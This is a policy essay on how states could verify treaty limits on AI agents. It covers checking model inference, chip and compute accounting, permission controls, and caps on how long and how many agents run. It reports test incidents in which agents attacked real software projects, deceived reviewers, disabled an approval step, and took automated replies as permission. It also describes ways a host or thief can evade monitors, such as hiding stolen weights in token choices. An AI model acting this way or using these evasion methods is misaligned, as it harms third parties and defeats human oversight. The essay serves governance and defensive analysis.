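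The researchers tested three open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, on 2,000 prompts. For each model, they collected about a million tokens from each of nine setups, some honest but on different hardware and some that they had altered. More than 98% of tokens usually matched exactly. With false alarms held to 1%, the test could detect a swap to a compressed copy of the model within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The host does no extra computation, and the inspector does less than the original run required, because a chip can check a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one.

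The results were weaker when the honest setups used a mixture of chips. For the 30-billion-weight model, simply averaging the scores no longer detected a small change in temperature, although another way of combining them did. The researchers also left one honest setup out of their main results because its rounding noise was as large as the effect of a real alteration. A state could deliberately choose noisy equipment to make cheating harder to detect.

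A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect the compressed copy. But it can't show that the model generated the text, because a host could write any text, feed it through the right model, and produce matching snapshots.

### A test against someone who is hiding

The DiFR experiments mostly imitate bugs and cost-cutting, but a treaty inspector may face a state that is working hard to deceive. Research on the theft of model weights is closer to that situation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack in which someone who controls a server sends out the model's weights hidden in ordinary answers. Wherever several next tokens would look natural, the server picks the one that encodes the next piece of the stolen file.

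The paper's defence also repeats the sampling with a known seed and flags tokens that the honest program would have been unlikely to produce. On a 30-billion-weight model, it cut the information a thief could get out unnoticed to under 0.5%. For a one-terabyte model, that stretches the theft from about a day to more than 200 days. The paper is less clear about how many honest tokens the defence would wrongly flag, giving the rate as under 10^-2 in one place and as 10^-2 per cent, a hundred times lower, in another.

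A later test found the method hard to use as an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied it to streams of 250 answers and raised the alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. The alarm went off on more than 98% of honest streams and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't said how to combine the ratings over time, so the test isn't entirely fair to them. But it does show that a low error rate per token can still produce constant false accusations once an inspector has watched enough traffic.

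Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues fix this by building up evidence across whole answers. The evidence *M* starts at 1, and after each answer they multiply it:

*M* (new) = *M* (old) × [1 + λ(*A* − *q*)]

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 otherwise. *q* is the highest rate of such mismatches that honest running could plausibly produce. λ controls how much each new answer counts, and the software sets it from earlier answers. The full method averages seven such tallies, each with its own definition of a suspicious mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If conditions stay as they were during calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

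This method caught every attack by thieves who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged an honest stream. Thieves who knew the seed could make the mismatches look like rounding by cheating only where two tokens were nearly tied. On two of the four models, they escaped detection almost every time. On one of these, they could send 0.03 bits per token without ever being detected. At that rate, sending a 256-bit password takes about 8,400 tokens, and sending a terabyte of weights takes about 260 trillion.

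Under a treaty, the host would have an advantage over the inspector because it runs the servers and knows the seeds. It would also supply the supposedly honest traffic that the inspector uses to calibrate the test, so it could cheat during calibration to make later cheating look normal. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion weights, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure for GPT-4-class models. Inspectors can already tell when a cooperative company is running the wrong model, but nobody has shown that they could catch a state that cheats carefully.

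### Adding up the chip-hours

Re-running checks the work that the host declared. To find out whether the same chips also did something else, an inspector can use compute accounting, which means checking that the declared work adds up to everything the chips could have done. Power meters show how long the chips were on. One version of the calculation is:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

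Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. A data centre that runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, and each chip can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at top speed. If the host declares 10^25 operations and the inspector assumes 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, which is nearly all of them. But if the host's engineers have reached 50% without telling the inspector, the same work needs only 5.6 million. The difference between the two figures is enough to keep about 1,900 chips busy on something else all month.

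Baker and colleagues would therefore have the inspector assume that the host is very efficient. An honest but less efficient operator then can't account for all of its chip time, so they suggest giving such operators technical help to become more efficient. Real utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, which leaves a lot of room for dispute. Agents make utilisation harder to judge because a chip may sit partly idle while they wait for a web page to load.

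The inspector could also try to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, or compare the pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. Both methods need much better models of how chips behave. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

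### What staff could reveal

The layers that rely on people need much less new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A government that used a project of this size to break a treaty would need many contributors to keep quiet.

Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building that the inspector guards. All visits would last equally long, so the employer couldn't tell who had talked. On a supervised computer, employees could read the parts of their company's declaration that concern their work and say whether those parts are true. Someone who knows nothing about a violation might still notice that the declared training code isn't the code the team used.

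Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the host country's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies before its own inspectors found them. But a government may refuse to reveal its sources, and other countries then have to decide whether to believe it.

No one knows how well these methods would work against a small, loyal team. Fewer people may also know about each project as AI takes over more of the engineering.

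### How long it would take to build

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development and deployment in data centres "within a few years". Their scheme would require states to build special verification hardware and install it in data centres. It would also require a data centre that both sides had verified, where they could analyse secret information without exposing it.

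Their summary table rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. It gives only a "maybe" after those five years for detecting and responding to a computing emergency, which states would surely want a treaty on agents to cover.

They deliberately assumed the worst about several things, including fast progress in algorithms and training that developers can spread across many small sites, which makes their conclusion more robust. They were more optimistic about politics, because five years of serious effort requires governments that want to make it. When Baker and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on the secure processors described above.

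Scher and Thiergart likewise think verifying many agreements is feasible, but warn that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. They suggest that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The agreement among the three reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share authors. Scher also worked on the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the RAND paper.

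### A harmful run may need one server

These estimates all concern large-scale computing, but a harmful agent can be small. A model with 10^12 weights takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and run it. In a month that server uses 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.08% of the total in the 10,000-chip data centre above, which is too small a difference for any plausible power meter to detect.

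Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous, though they also see an advantage in leaving small users alone. They think analogue sensors would probably miss a small deployment because it would fall within the margin of error. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies would probably miss it too, because so few people would need to know about it. Only the chip features and the network taps might catch it, and those are the layers that still need the most engineering.

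The size of the violation therefore matters more than whether the rule concerns training or agents. If a company lets every agent it runs ignore a limit on permissions, the practice will show up in thousands of responses, and sampling should find it. But if a single run breaks into a hospital, an inspector may find no sign of it until the hospital reports it.

Monitoring all of a model's inference is easier if every copy is in a known place. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and watching it closely. Research on weight theft is useful to a treaty here, because slowing a theft from a day to most of a year gives guards time to find the thief.

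### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, as with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, no one can keep them in one place, and no declaration by a company or government will show who is running a copy. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored are enough for two of the eight-chip servers described above.

How much this weakens a treaty depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. If the gap is a year, a rule that works only in declared data centres controls each new ability for about a year. After that, anyone with a suitable server can run agents that have it. A shorter gap leaves governments less time to prepare banks and hospitals for such agents.

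Spreading the work over many owners' servers makes it even harder to detect. The slow cables that prevent large-scale training wouldn't stop agents from working together, because agents need only send each other text. Someone could run a thousand agents on rented servers in a dozen countries, and each owner would see one ordinary customer. Baker and colleagues expect that a violation spread this widely would need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. That seems right for people who know what they are taking part in, but a company that rents out servers usually doesn't know what its customers are running.

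### Secret and military use

A state may also refuse to show its most sensitive work to anyone. Other governments would want to limit an intelligence agency's hacking agent, for example, but the agency would be very unlikely to declare it. Harack and colleagues assume that such uses will exist and that treaties may have to cover them. For data centres, they propose letting the inspector learn only whether the work followed the rules.

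A defence ministry would still have to admit that the data centre exists and let in devices that a rival had helped to design. There is some precedent for this, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although the information would have been useful for targeting. But the location of a base reveals much less than a device that reads the data passing between a data centre's computers.

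The Oxford report is much more pessimistic about AI in weapons and other mobile devices. It rates the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of work. A drone can't stay connected to an inspector's monitoring equipment while it flies, and no army wants to show an enemy how its weapons choose targets. If a treaty exempted all military computing to avoid the argument, a government could move a forbidden agent from a company to an army and keep running it.

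### What chip registries and release rules could add

Supporters of verification reply that hidden computing still needs chips, and chips are easier to follow than software. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because a state can hide a building or divide the work among many small ones. Timing a chip's replies to signals from servers around the world could also help to verify its location, since the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from each server. However, a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

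A chip registry catches large violations far more reliably than small ones. Suppose a country has 4 million registered chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, and inspectors check whether a random sample are where they should be. If the government has diverted 4,000 chips, a sample of 4,000 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If it has diverted eight, enough for a single server, inspectors would have to check about a million chips to have a 90% chance. Inspectors would also have to trace the owners of chips sold before the registry began.

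Technology could do some of this checking. Baker and colleagues describe chip licences, like those in Aguirre's metering plan, that an inspector would renew only while the chip was being used within the rules. A stolen server would soon become useless because its licences would expire, but the design depends on chip security that hackers have repeatedly broken.

States could also agree that no developer may publish the weights of a model above a certain level of ability. Other governments could check this without inspectors, since they could download any published model themselves. But they would discover a breach only after the release, when it was too late to get the weights back. The ban wouldn't stop theft or private sales, and companies that depend on open models would lose a great deal.

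Developers could also train models to refuse to help break an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably achievable for current systems with a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. It would help most with models that stay under their developer's control, because anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusal out.

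## Limits on what agents are permitted to do

A developer can limit an agent by training its model to refuse certain requests. A permission rule can also place limits in the software, machines and networks that the agent works through. For example, the agent might need a person's approval before it moves money, or might be able to reach only the servers on a list.

### Four places to stop an action

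Suppose a coding agent at a bank is about to install a software package from a public website. Programmers do this routinely, but a package can contain malicious code, so the bank has good reason to control what the agent installs. It can do so at four points, which range from most to least reliant on the model behaving well.

The bank can start by adding an instruction to the text the model receives at the start of the run, telling it to install only approved packages. The model usually complies, but if it doesn't, the instruction can't block the installation. An attacker may also have planted instructions in the web pages and files the model reads during the run.

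A policy check examines the agent's tool calls. When the agent asks to install the package, ordinary software compares the request with a set of rules, then runs it, blocks it or holds it until a person approves. This works even if the model fails to follow its instructions. But the software can only check the request as written. If the agent is allowed to run its own scripts, it could write one that downloads the package, and a check that looks only for install commands would let the script through.

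A sandbox is a sealed-off virtual machine where the agent's commands run. The package still installs, but on a machine that holds no passwords or customer records and that the bank can delete afterwards. The protection fails if the agent finds a flaw that lets it escape. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a benchmark in March 2026 that measures how well agents can escape sandboxes.

The network boundary is a firewall outside the sandbox that passes traffic only to addresses on the bank's list. If the package's website isn't on the list, the download fails, however the agent words its request. The bank can check packages and keep copies on a server inside the boundary. A firewall that sees only the address can't distinguish between different uses of the same website. For example, people both download and post code on a code-sharing site, so the firewall has to allow both or block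 both.

Ansari points out that controls on the platform around a model can survive fine-tuning, which removes the controls built into the model.

### Why instructions are not enough

In July 2026 AISI gave agents an exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times, with seven models and two networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, all on the live internet and aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

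AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents internet access to download tools and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block this kind of activity. The agents did everything through that internet connection, which also let them contact strangers, and none broke out of the sandbox.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, so nine in 43 shouldn't be read as a failure rate of 21%. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

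The July runs were also an imperfect test of whether agents obey instructions. The prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but OpenAI notes that it didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which made the task seem impossible within its intended scope. The misconfiguration explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents behaved the same way with a correct prompt.

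A second AISI test, in September, came closer to isolating the effect of instructions. It looked for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how language models simulated everything the agent dealt with, so no real system was at risk. AISI again switched the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the agent to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target outside that list.

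AISI's main reservation is that a model might attack people it believes are simulated but leave real people alone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. A model's claim that it thought it was being tested is therefore a weak defence, and the paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has mentioned a simulation.

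OpenAI gives a more favourable account of Astra, saying that it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and citing a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's and AISI's findings could both be right, because ordinary coding rarely gives an agent a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI built its scenarios around the kind of exercise in which agents had already gone wrong. OpenAI's figures would be more useful to a company choosing a coding assistant, but a treaty meant to prevent serious harm has to cover the situations AISI tested.

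How well an instruction works also depends heavily on the model. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed one of the July runs from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, against 0–13% for three other models. But according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI has tested sometimes attempted an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action in its cyber evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

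If a treaty only required developers to give their agents the right instructions, its protection would therefore change with every new model. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". To meet that standard, a treaty would have to require policy checks, sandboxes and network boundaries.

### Scales of autonomy

Negotiators can't write a firewall list for every agent, so they might look for a general measure of how much freedom an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, uses these levels. The last column of this table applies them to the bank's coding agent.

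| Level and user's role | How user and agent share the work | What happens to the package |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user directs every action | The agent installs it only on the user's command |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any point | Either may install it |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | The agent may ask which package the user prefers, then installs it |
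| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs approval | The agent installs it, unless its settings require approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs or switch it off | The agent installs it |

*TrustX* cites the standard levels of driving automation as a sign that a scale like this can support regulation. But driving is a single task, and an agent may have hundreds. The bank could let its agent search the web freely but require approval for every payment, which would put the agent at level 5 for searches and level 4 for payments.

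The published scales also measure different things. One scale compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) ranks systems by how many kinds of task they can do, so a system that automates a single task is at the lowest level, "restricted autonomy". An agent that only pays invoices, and does so without asking anyone first, would be at the bottom of that scale and at the top of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's.

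Margaret Mitchell and co-authors have argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. To ban them, the treaty would have to define full autonomy, and researchers disagree about whether it already exists. According to *Defining AI Agents*, no fully autonomous agent is in operation yet. *TrustX* describes level 5 as full autonomy, and Feng and colleagues give two existing systems as examples of that level. One of them, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft. Depending on the definition, the ban would cover either no existing agents or systems such as Voyager.

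*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers wording that a lawyer could use more easily, because it separates what an agent may do from how independently it may do it. At level A2, the agent can take a "consequential" action only after a person or an equivalent outside check has confirmed it. At A3, it acts alone within fixed bounds, and at A4 it can also pass limited authority to other agents. A treaty could set A2 for payments and A3 for web searches instead of giving the whole agent a single grade.

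Two governments could still disagree about whether installing a package is consequential. None of these scales is precise enough for a treaty by itself, so the treaty would have to name the actions it covers.

### Banned actions, allowed actions and approvals

A list of banned actions would be the easiest to negotiate because it can be short. States that disagree about almost everything else might agree, for instance, that no agent may copy its own weights to another server. But anything the drafters forget stays legal. AISI's July prompt had a similar gap. It listed the networks that were in scope and some systems that weren't, but the rest of the internet was on neither list.

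A list of allowed actions reverses the default, so an agent can't do anything the list leaves out. AISI is moving this way in its own tests, where staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it automatically. To be of much use, the list would have to specify websites and what the agent may do on each, because allowing "a web browser" allows nearly everything people do on the web, including opening bank accounts and sending threats. Someone would also have to keep the list up to date. No international body could write and update lists for every company, so a treaty would probably set the default and leave the lists to national regulators.

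The third option is to require human approval for certain classes of action, such as payments, publishing code or creating accounts. This gives agents more room than an allowed list and still catches the actions most likely to hurt someone. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent "meaningless approvals", which is difficult because careful review takes so much staff time. If a company runs 1,000 agents, and each needs 20 approvals a day that take two minutes each, the company needs more than 80 full-time staff just to review them. It will be tempted to use only a few employees and have them approve requests without checking them.

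In the September test, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The simulation sent an automated reply telling Astra to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When approval comes as a message in the conversation, the agent has to interpret what the person meant. A treaty should therefore require the approval to work through the policy check, which would keep the tool locked until a named person released it.

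### Checking a setting that takes seconds to change

A permission may be a single line in a configuration file, so it can easily be changed between inspections. An inspector could visit on Monday and see that a company's agents can reach only 40 approved websites. On Tuesday an employee could give them access to the whole internet, then restore the list before the next visit. The data centre would hold the same chips, draw about the same power and run the same model throughout. An agent might also make such a change itself. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* mentions a case in OpenAI's simulation where Astra switched off the approval step for individual actions.

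Attestation could help if the hardware's signed statement covered the permission file as well as the model. But AI chips only generate the text of a tool call, and an ordinary server carries it out, possibly in another country. A government could show inspectors a data centre with excellent policy checks while sending some of its agents' calls to a server with none. To catch this, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary servers too, which are far more numerous than AI chips and much harder to trace.

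A foreign government could test agents on sale to the public more cheaply than by sending an inspector. It could open an account under an ordinary name and ask the agent to do something harmless that the treaty forbids, such as installing an unapproved package on a test machine. If the agent does it, the government has its own evidence of a breach. A refusal would be weaker evidence of compliance, because the company might have recognised the account. The method also wouldn't work for agents that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

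Hardware that checks every request would be harder to evade. Scher and Thiergart discuss inference classifiers, which resemble the filters AI companies already use to catch misuse, and secure processors that could sit next to AI chips. Combining the two could produce a chip that computes only with an approved classifier's permission. Before each step of a run, the classifier would read the text going into the model and sort it into permitted or forbidden. If the text was permitted, the classifier would add a digital signature, which the secure processor would check before letting the chip run. The processor could also hold back each tool call the model wrote until the classifier had read it.

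Unlike an inspection, such a chip would give a foreign government evidence about what happened between visits. If the hardware was sound, the government would know that the chip had run nothing without the classifier's approval, even if the company had changed its configuration files.

The chip couldn't confirm that the classifier had sorted the requests correctly. A tool call that pays a supplier £900 looks the same whether or not anyone authorised it, and an agent can divide a harmful job into steps that each look innocent. The chip also wouldn't reveal anything about the accounts and passwords on the server that carries out the calls. A host that can study the classifier can practise until its requests get through, but few governments would let a rival install a program in their data centres that they couldn't examine.

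Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing and testing one version of the secure processor would take under two years. Two rival governments would still have to build a classifier that both trusted, then keep agreeing on updates as agents changed. The paper lists chips that can perform only selected AI activities among the mechanisms whose development must start early.

### The cost to legitimate users

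A classifier that controlled a country's chips would have to be extremely accurate. If agents there made a billion tool calls a day and the classifier wrongly stopped one in 10,000, it would interrupt 100,000 legitimate actions daily. Some would be trivial, but others might be hospital orders or repairs to a power company's software.

Limits can also hinder people defending themselves against an attack. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models and ran into their guardrails. Axios reports that it instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The developers had set those guardrails themselves, but an international rule could have the same effect on a larger scale. Users with urgent, lawful work would switch to a model without limits, and some would keep using it afterwards.

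A rule disrupts agents' work less if it covers few actions. Requiring approval before an agent publishes code or opens a payment account would not affect most runs. A network boundary that lets agents use a wide range of approved packages would only occasionally delay a programmer who needed a new one. Requiring approval for every outside website would make many agents barely worth using.

Security researchers would need an exemption, because they test what agents do without safeguards. AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. But the AISI and Hugging Face incidents both began in security tests, so a complete exemption would remove the limits where agents have already caused trouble. A narrower exemption could let researchers switch off the classifiers but require them to keep the network boundary closed, with copies of the necessary tools inside. The tests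 would be somewhat less realistic, because the agents would have access only to a simulated internet.

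## Limits on how long agents run and how many run at once

A run-length cap limits how much work an agent may do on one task before it must stop for a person to review that work. A concurrency cap limits how many agents may run at the same time for one task, company or country. Permissions don't set either limit, because they only restrict what an agent can do.

### Four quantities to cap

The length of a run can be measured in hours, tokens or steps, and a treaty that limits length without naming a unit would leave each government to choose one. A software project shows how far these measures differ. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust.

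| What the treaty caps | Amount in the Bun project | How a developer could get round the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 11 days, or about 264 hours | Use more agents or faster chips |
| Tokens or compute per run | 690 million tokens written and 5.9 billion new tokens read | Use a model that needs fewer tokens |
| Steps between human reviews | Not published | Have the agent write a script that takes many actions in one step |
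| Agents running together | About 64 at the peak | Run fewer agents for longer |

A token cap still works when chips get faster, because an agent that writes twice as quickly uses up its allowance twice as quickly. But token counts are a poor guide to harm. An agent might use 100,000 tokens on a harmless question, while the command to delete a database takes about twenty. A cap on steps between reviews is closer to what governments worry about, provided it counts the actions inside a script as well as the command that starts it.

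Any of the first three caps would need to apply to all the agents on a task combined. If 64 agents worked for the whole 264 hours, they did about 16,900 agent-hours of work.

### What a 16-hour time horizon means

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Reports on AI progress often present the time horizon as the number of hours an agent can work, usually using figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. A negotiator might mistakenly copy such a figure into a treaty as a limit on how long agents run.

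METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

*P*(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

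Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The formula doesn't include the agent's running time. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in about four.

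In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the result shows that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours, but METR explicitly rejects interpreting horizons as running times. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

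Real running times are much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, although METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was then nearly five hours. The data cover interactive sessions up to early 2026, so they exclude agents set up to work overnight.

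A treaty could still use the horizon to decide which models need a cap, but it would be an unreliable basis for a legal limit. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, GPT-5's rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to more than three and a half hours, although the model hadn't changed. An agent also isn't necessarily reliable on every task shorter than its horizon. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

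### Why a limit must follow the task

Suppose a treaty bars agents from running for more than eight hours. Shortly before its time is up, an agent writes a file with its goal, its progress, the passwords it needs and its next step. A program then starts a new agent, which reads the file and carries on. The work can continue for a year this way without any agent breaking the limit.

Developers already organise long projects this way, for ordinary engineering reasons. Before any agent translated Bun's code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which saved the conclusions as a guide. More agents then worked out when the program could safely free each piece of memory, and saved their answers in a second file for other agents to use. Then one agent translated each file, two others checked it for mistakes and a fourth made corrections.

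When the translated code wouldn't compile, the software produced a list of about 16,000 errors, and agents worked through it. They didn't need to remember the whole project, because the files held what they needed to know. Sumner doesn't say how long each agent ran, but an eight-hour limit on individual agents would probably have made little difference.

The project also shows that a model's time horizon does little to limit what a group of agents can do. Sumner thinks the translation would have taken three engineers about a year. METR might not count it as one task of that length. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and much of the Bun project could be divided in a similar way.

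One agent can also pick up another's work without the developer planning it, as happened in AISI's July exercise.

Under a workable cap, each task would therefore get an identifier and a budget of agent-hours when a person starts it. Every sub-agent and every successor would carry the same identifier and draw on the same budget. With 100 agent-hours, a company could run one agent for 100 hours or 100 agents for one hour each. When the budget ran out, all of them would stop until a person had reviewed the work.

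The difficult part is deciding when one task ends and another begins. Since the translation, Bun's developers have run software that searches for bugs around the clock and sends them to Claude to fix. If using any file from an earlier task counted as continuing it, this maintenance would be one task that never ended. But if a new prompt were enough to start a new task, a company could send one automatically every seven hours to avoid the limit. A better rule would give a task a fresh budget only after a named person had looked at what the last agents were passing on and approved further work. Negotiators would still have to decide how carefully that person must look.

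AI companies often can't tell which requests belong to the same task. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code because it makes the product. When customers use its models through their own software, the company has "no reliable way" to group requests into sessions. It could require a task identifier with every request, but a customer could use a new one each time.

Checking customers' identities would help less than it does with training. Ansari points out that training usually involves large, identifiable customers and long jobs, whereas inference providers receive huge numbers of small requests, often generated by programs. His list of threats also includes users who spread their requests over many false identities. For example, a customer with ten accounts could run ten agents on each and exceed a cap of 50 agents per customer.

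### Counting agents from outside

An inspector who can't see individual tasks might try to estimate the number of agents with compute accounting, by working out how much computation the data centre does in total. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. If they run at 10% of their top speed, which is plausible when chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, then:

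10,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 = 10^18 FLOP per second

10^18 ÷ (2 × 10^11 FLOP per token) = 5 million tokens per second

5 million ÷ 50 tokens per second for each agent = 100,000 agents

The second line assumes a model that uses 10^11 of its weights for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. A 1% error in the inspector's total is enough to hide 1,000 agents, and an error that small would be remarkably good. If the chips actually run at 11% of their top speed instead of 10%, the data centre has room for another 10,000 agents.

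Agents also vary widely in how much computation they use. In the Bun project, the model read between eight and nine new tokens for every one it wrote, and reading a token takes roughly as many operations as writing one. Counting both, 64 agents working throughout would each have averaged about 108 tokens a second. The data centre could run only about 46,000 agents at that rate, but it could run many more than 100,000 if they spent most of their time waiting for websites or people to respond.

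Anthropic hasn't published how much computation Claude needs per token. If it needed the same 2 × 10^11 FLOP, the whole translation used about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, not counting the computation for rereading stored text. The data centre in the example could do that much computation in 22 minutes. Over the 11 days, the project would have used 0.14% of the data centre's capacity, so seven similar projects running at once would have fallen within a 1% error.

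Aggregate measurement could therefore check a ceiling on all the inference in a large data centre, if the ceiling allowed a wide margin for error. It could also check a very loose cap on how many agents run at once. If two governments agreed on the smallest model that concerned them and the slowest useful speed for an agent, they could calculate the maximum number of agents that a given number of chips could run. That might show that a small site couldn't be running 100,000 agents, but it wouldn't help check a limit of 50 agents per task.

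This kind of measurement can't check limits on individual runs. One agent that works for 100 hours uses as much computation as 100 similar agents that each work for an hour, so the total doesn't show how long each run lasted or how many tokens it used. A power meter also can't show whether a person reviewed anything.

Governments could limit how long agents run without a break by requiring every chip in a data centre to stop for ten minutes each night. This would be easy to check because power meters would show the pause, but it would achieve almost nothing because the agents could resume from their notes afterwards.

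### What the caps would interrupt

A one-hour time limit would have affected fewer than one in a thousand of the Claude Code turns that Anthropic measured, and most of those users would never have noticed it. It would restrict people running large automated projects, where an agent can also do the most before anyone checks on it.

A daily review might not have slowed the Bun project much, because Sumner was already watching it. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and had Claude change the instructions when something went wrong. He couldn't have checked everything himself, because the agents produced more than a million lines, an average of over 90,000 a day. He relied partly on reviews by other agents and on a set of tests with more than a million checks. The finished translation passed every test but introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

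A cap of 16 agents would have delayed the project more. If the work had slowed in proportion, it would have taken 44 days instead of 11. The delay might have been shorter, because some of the time went on slow disks and waiting for tests. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in making the project look impressive, but he also reports many mistakes made during it.

Even a very short limit on run time would have come too late to prevent one of these mistakes. About two minutes after the agents started on all 1,448 files, several used commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work. Sumner fixed the problem by banning those commands, which is a limit on permissions, and later dividing the agents among four separate copies of the code.

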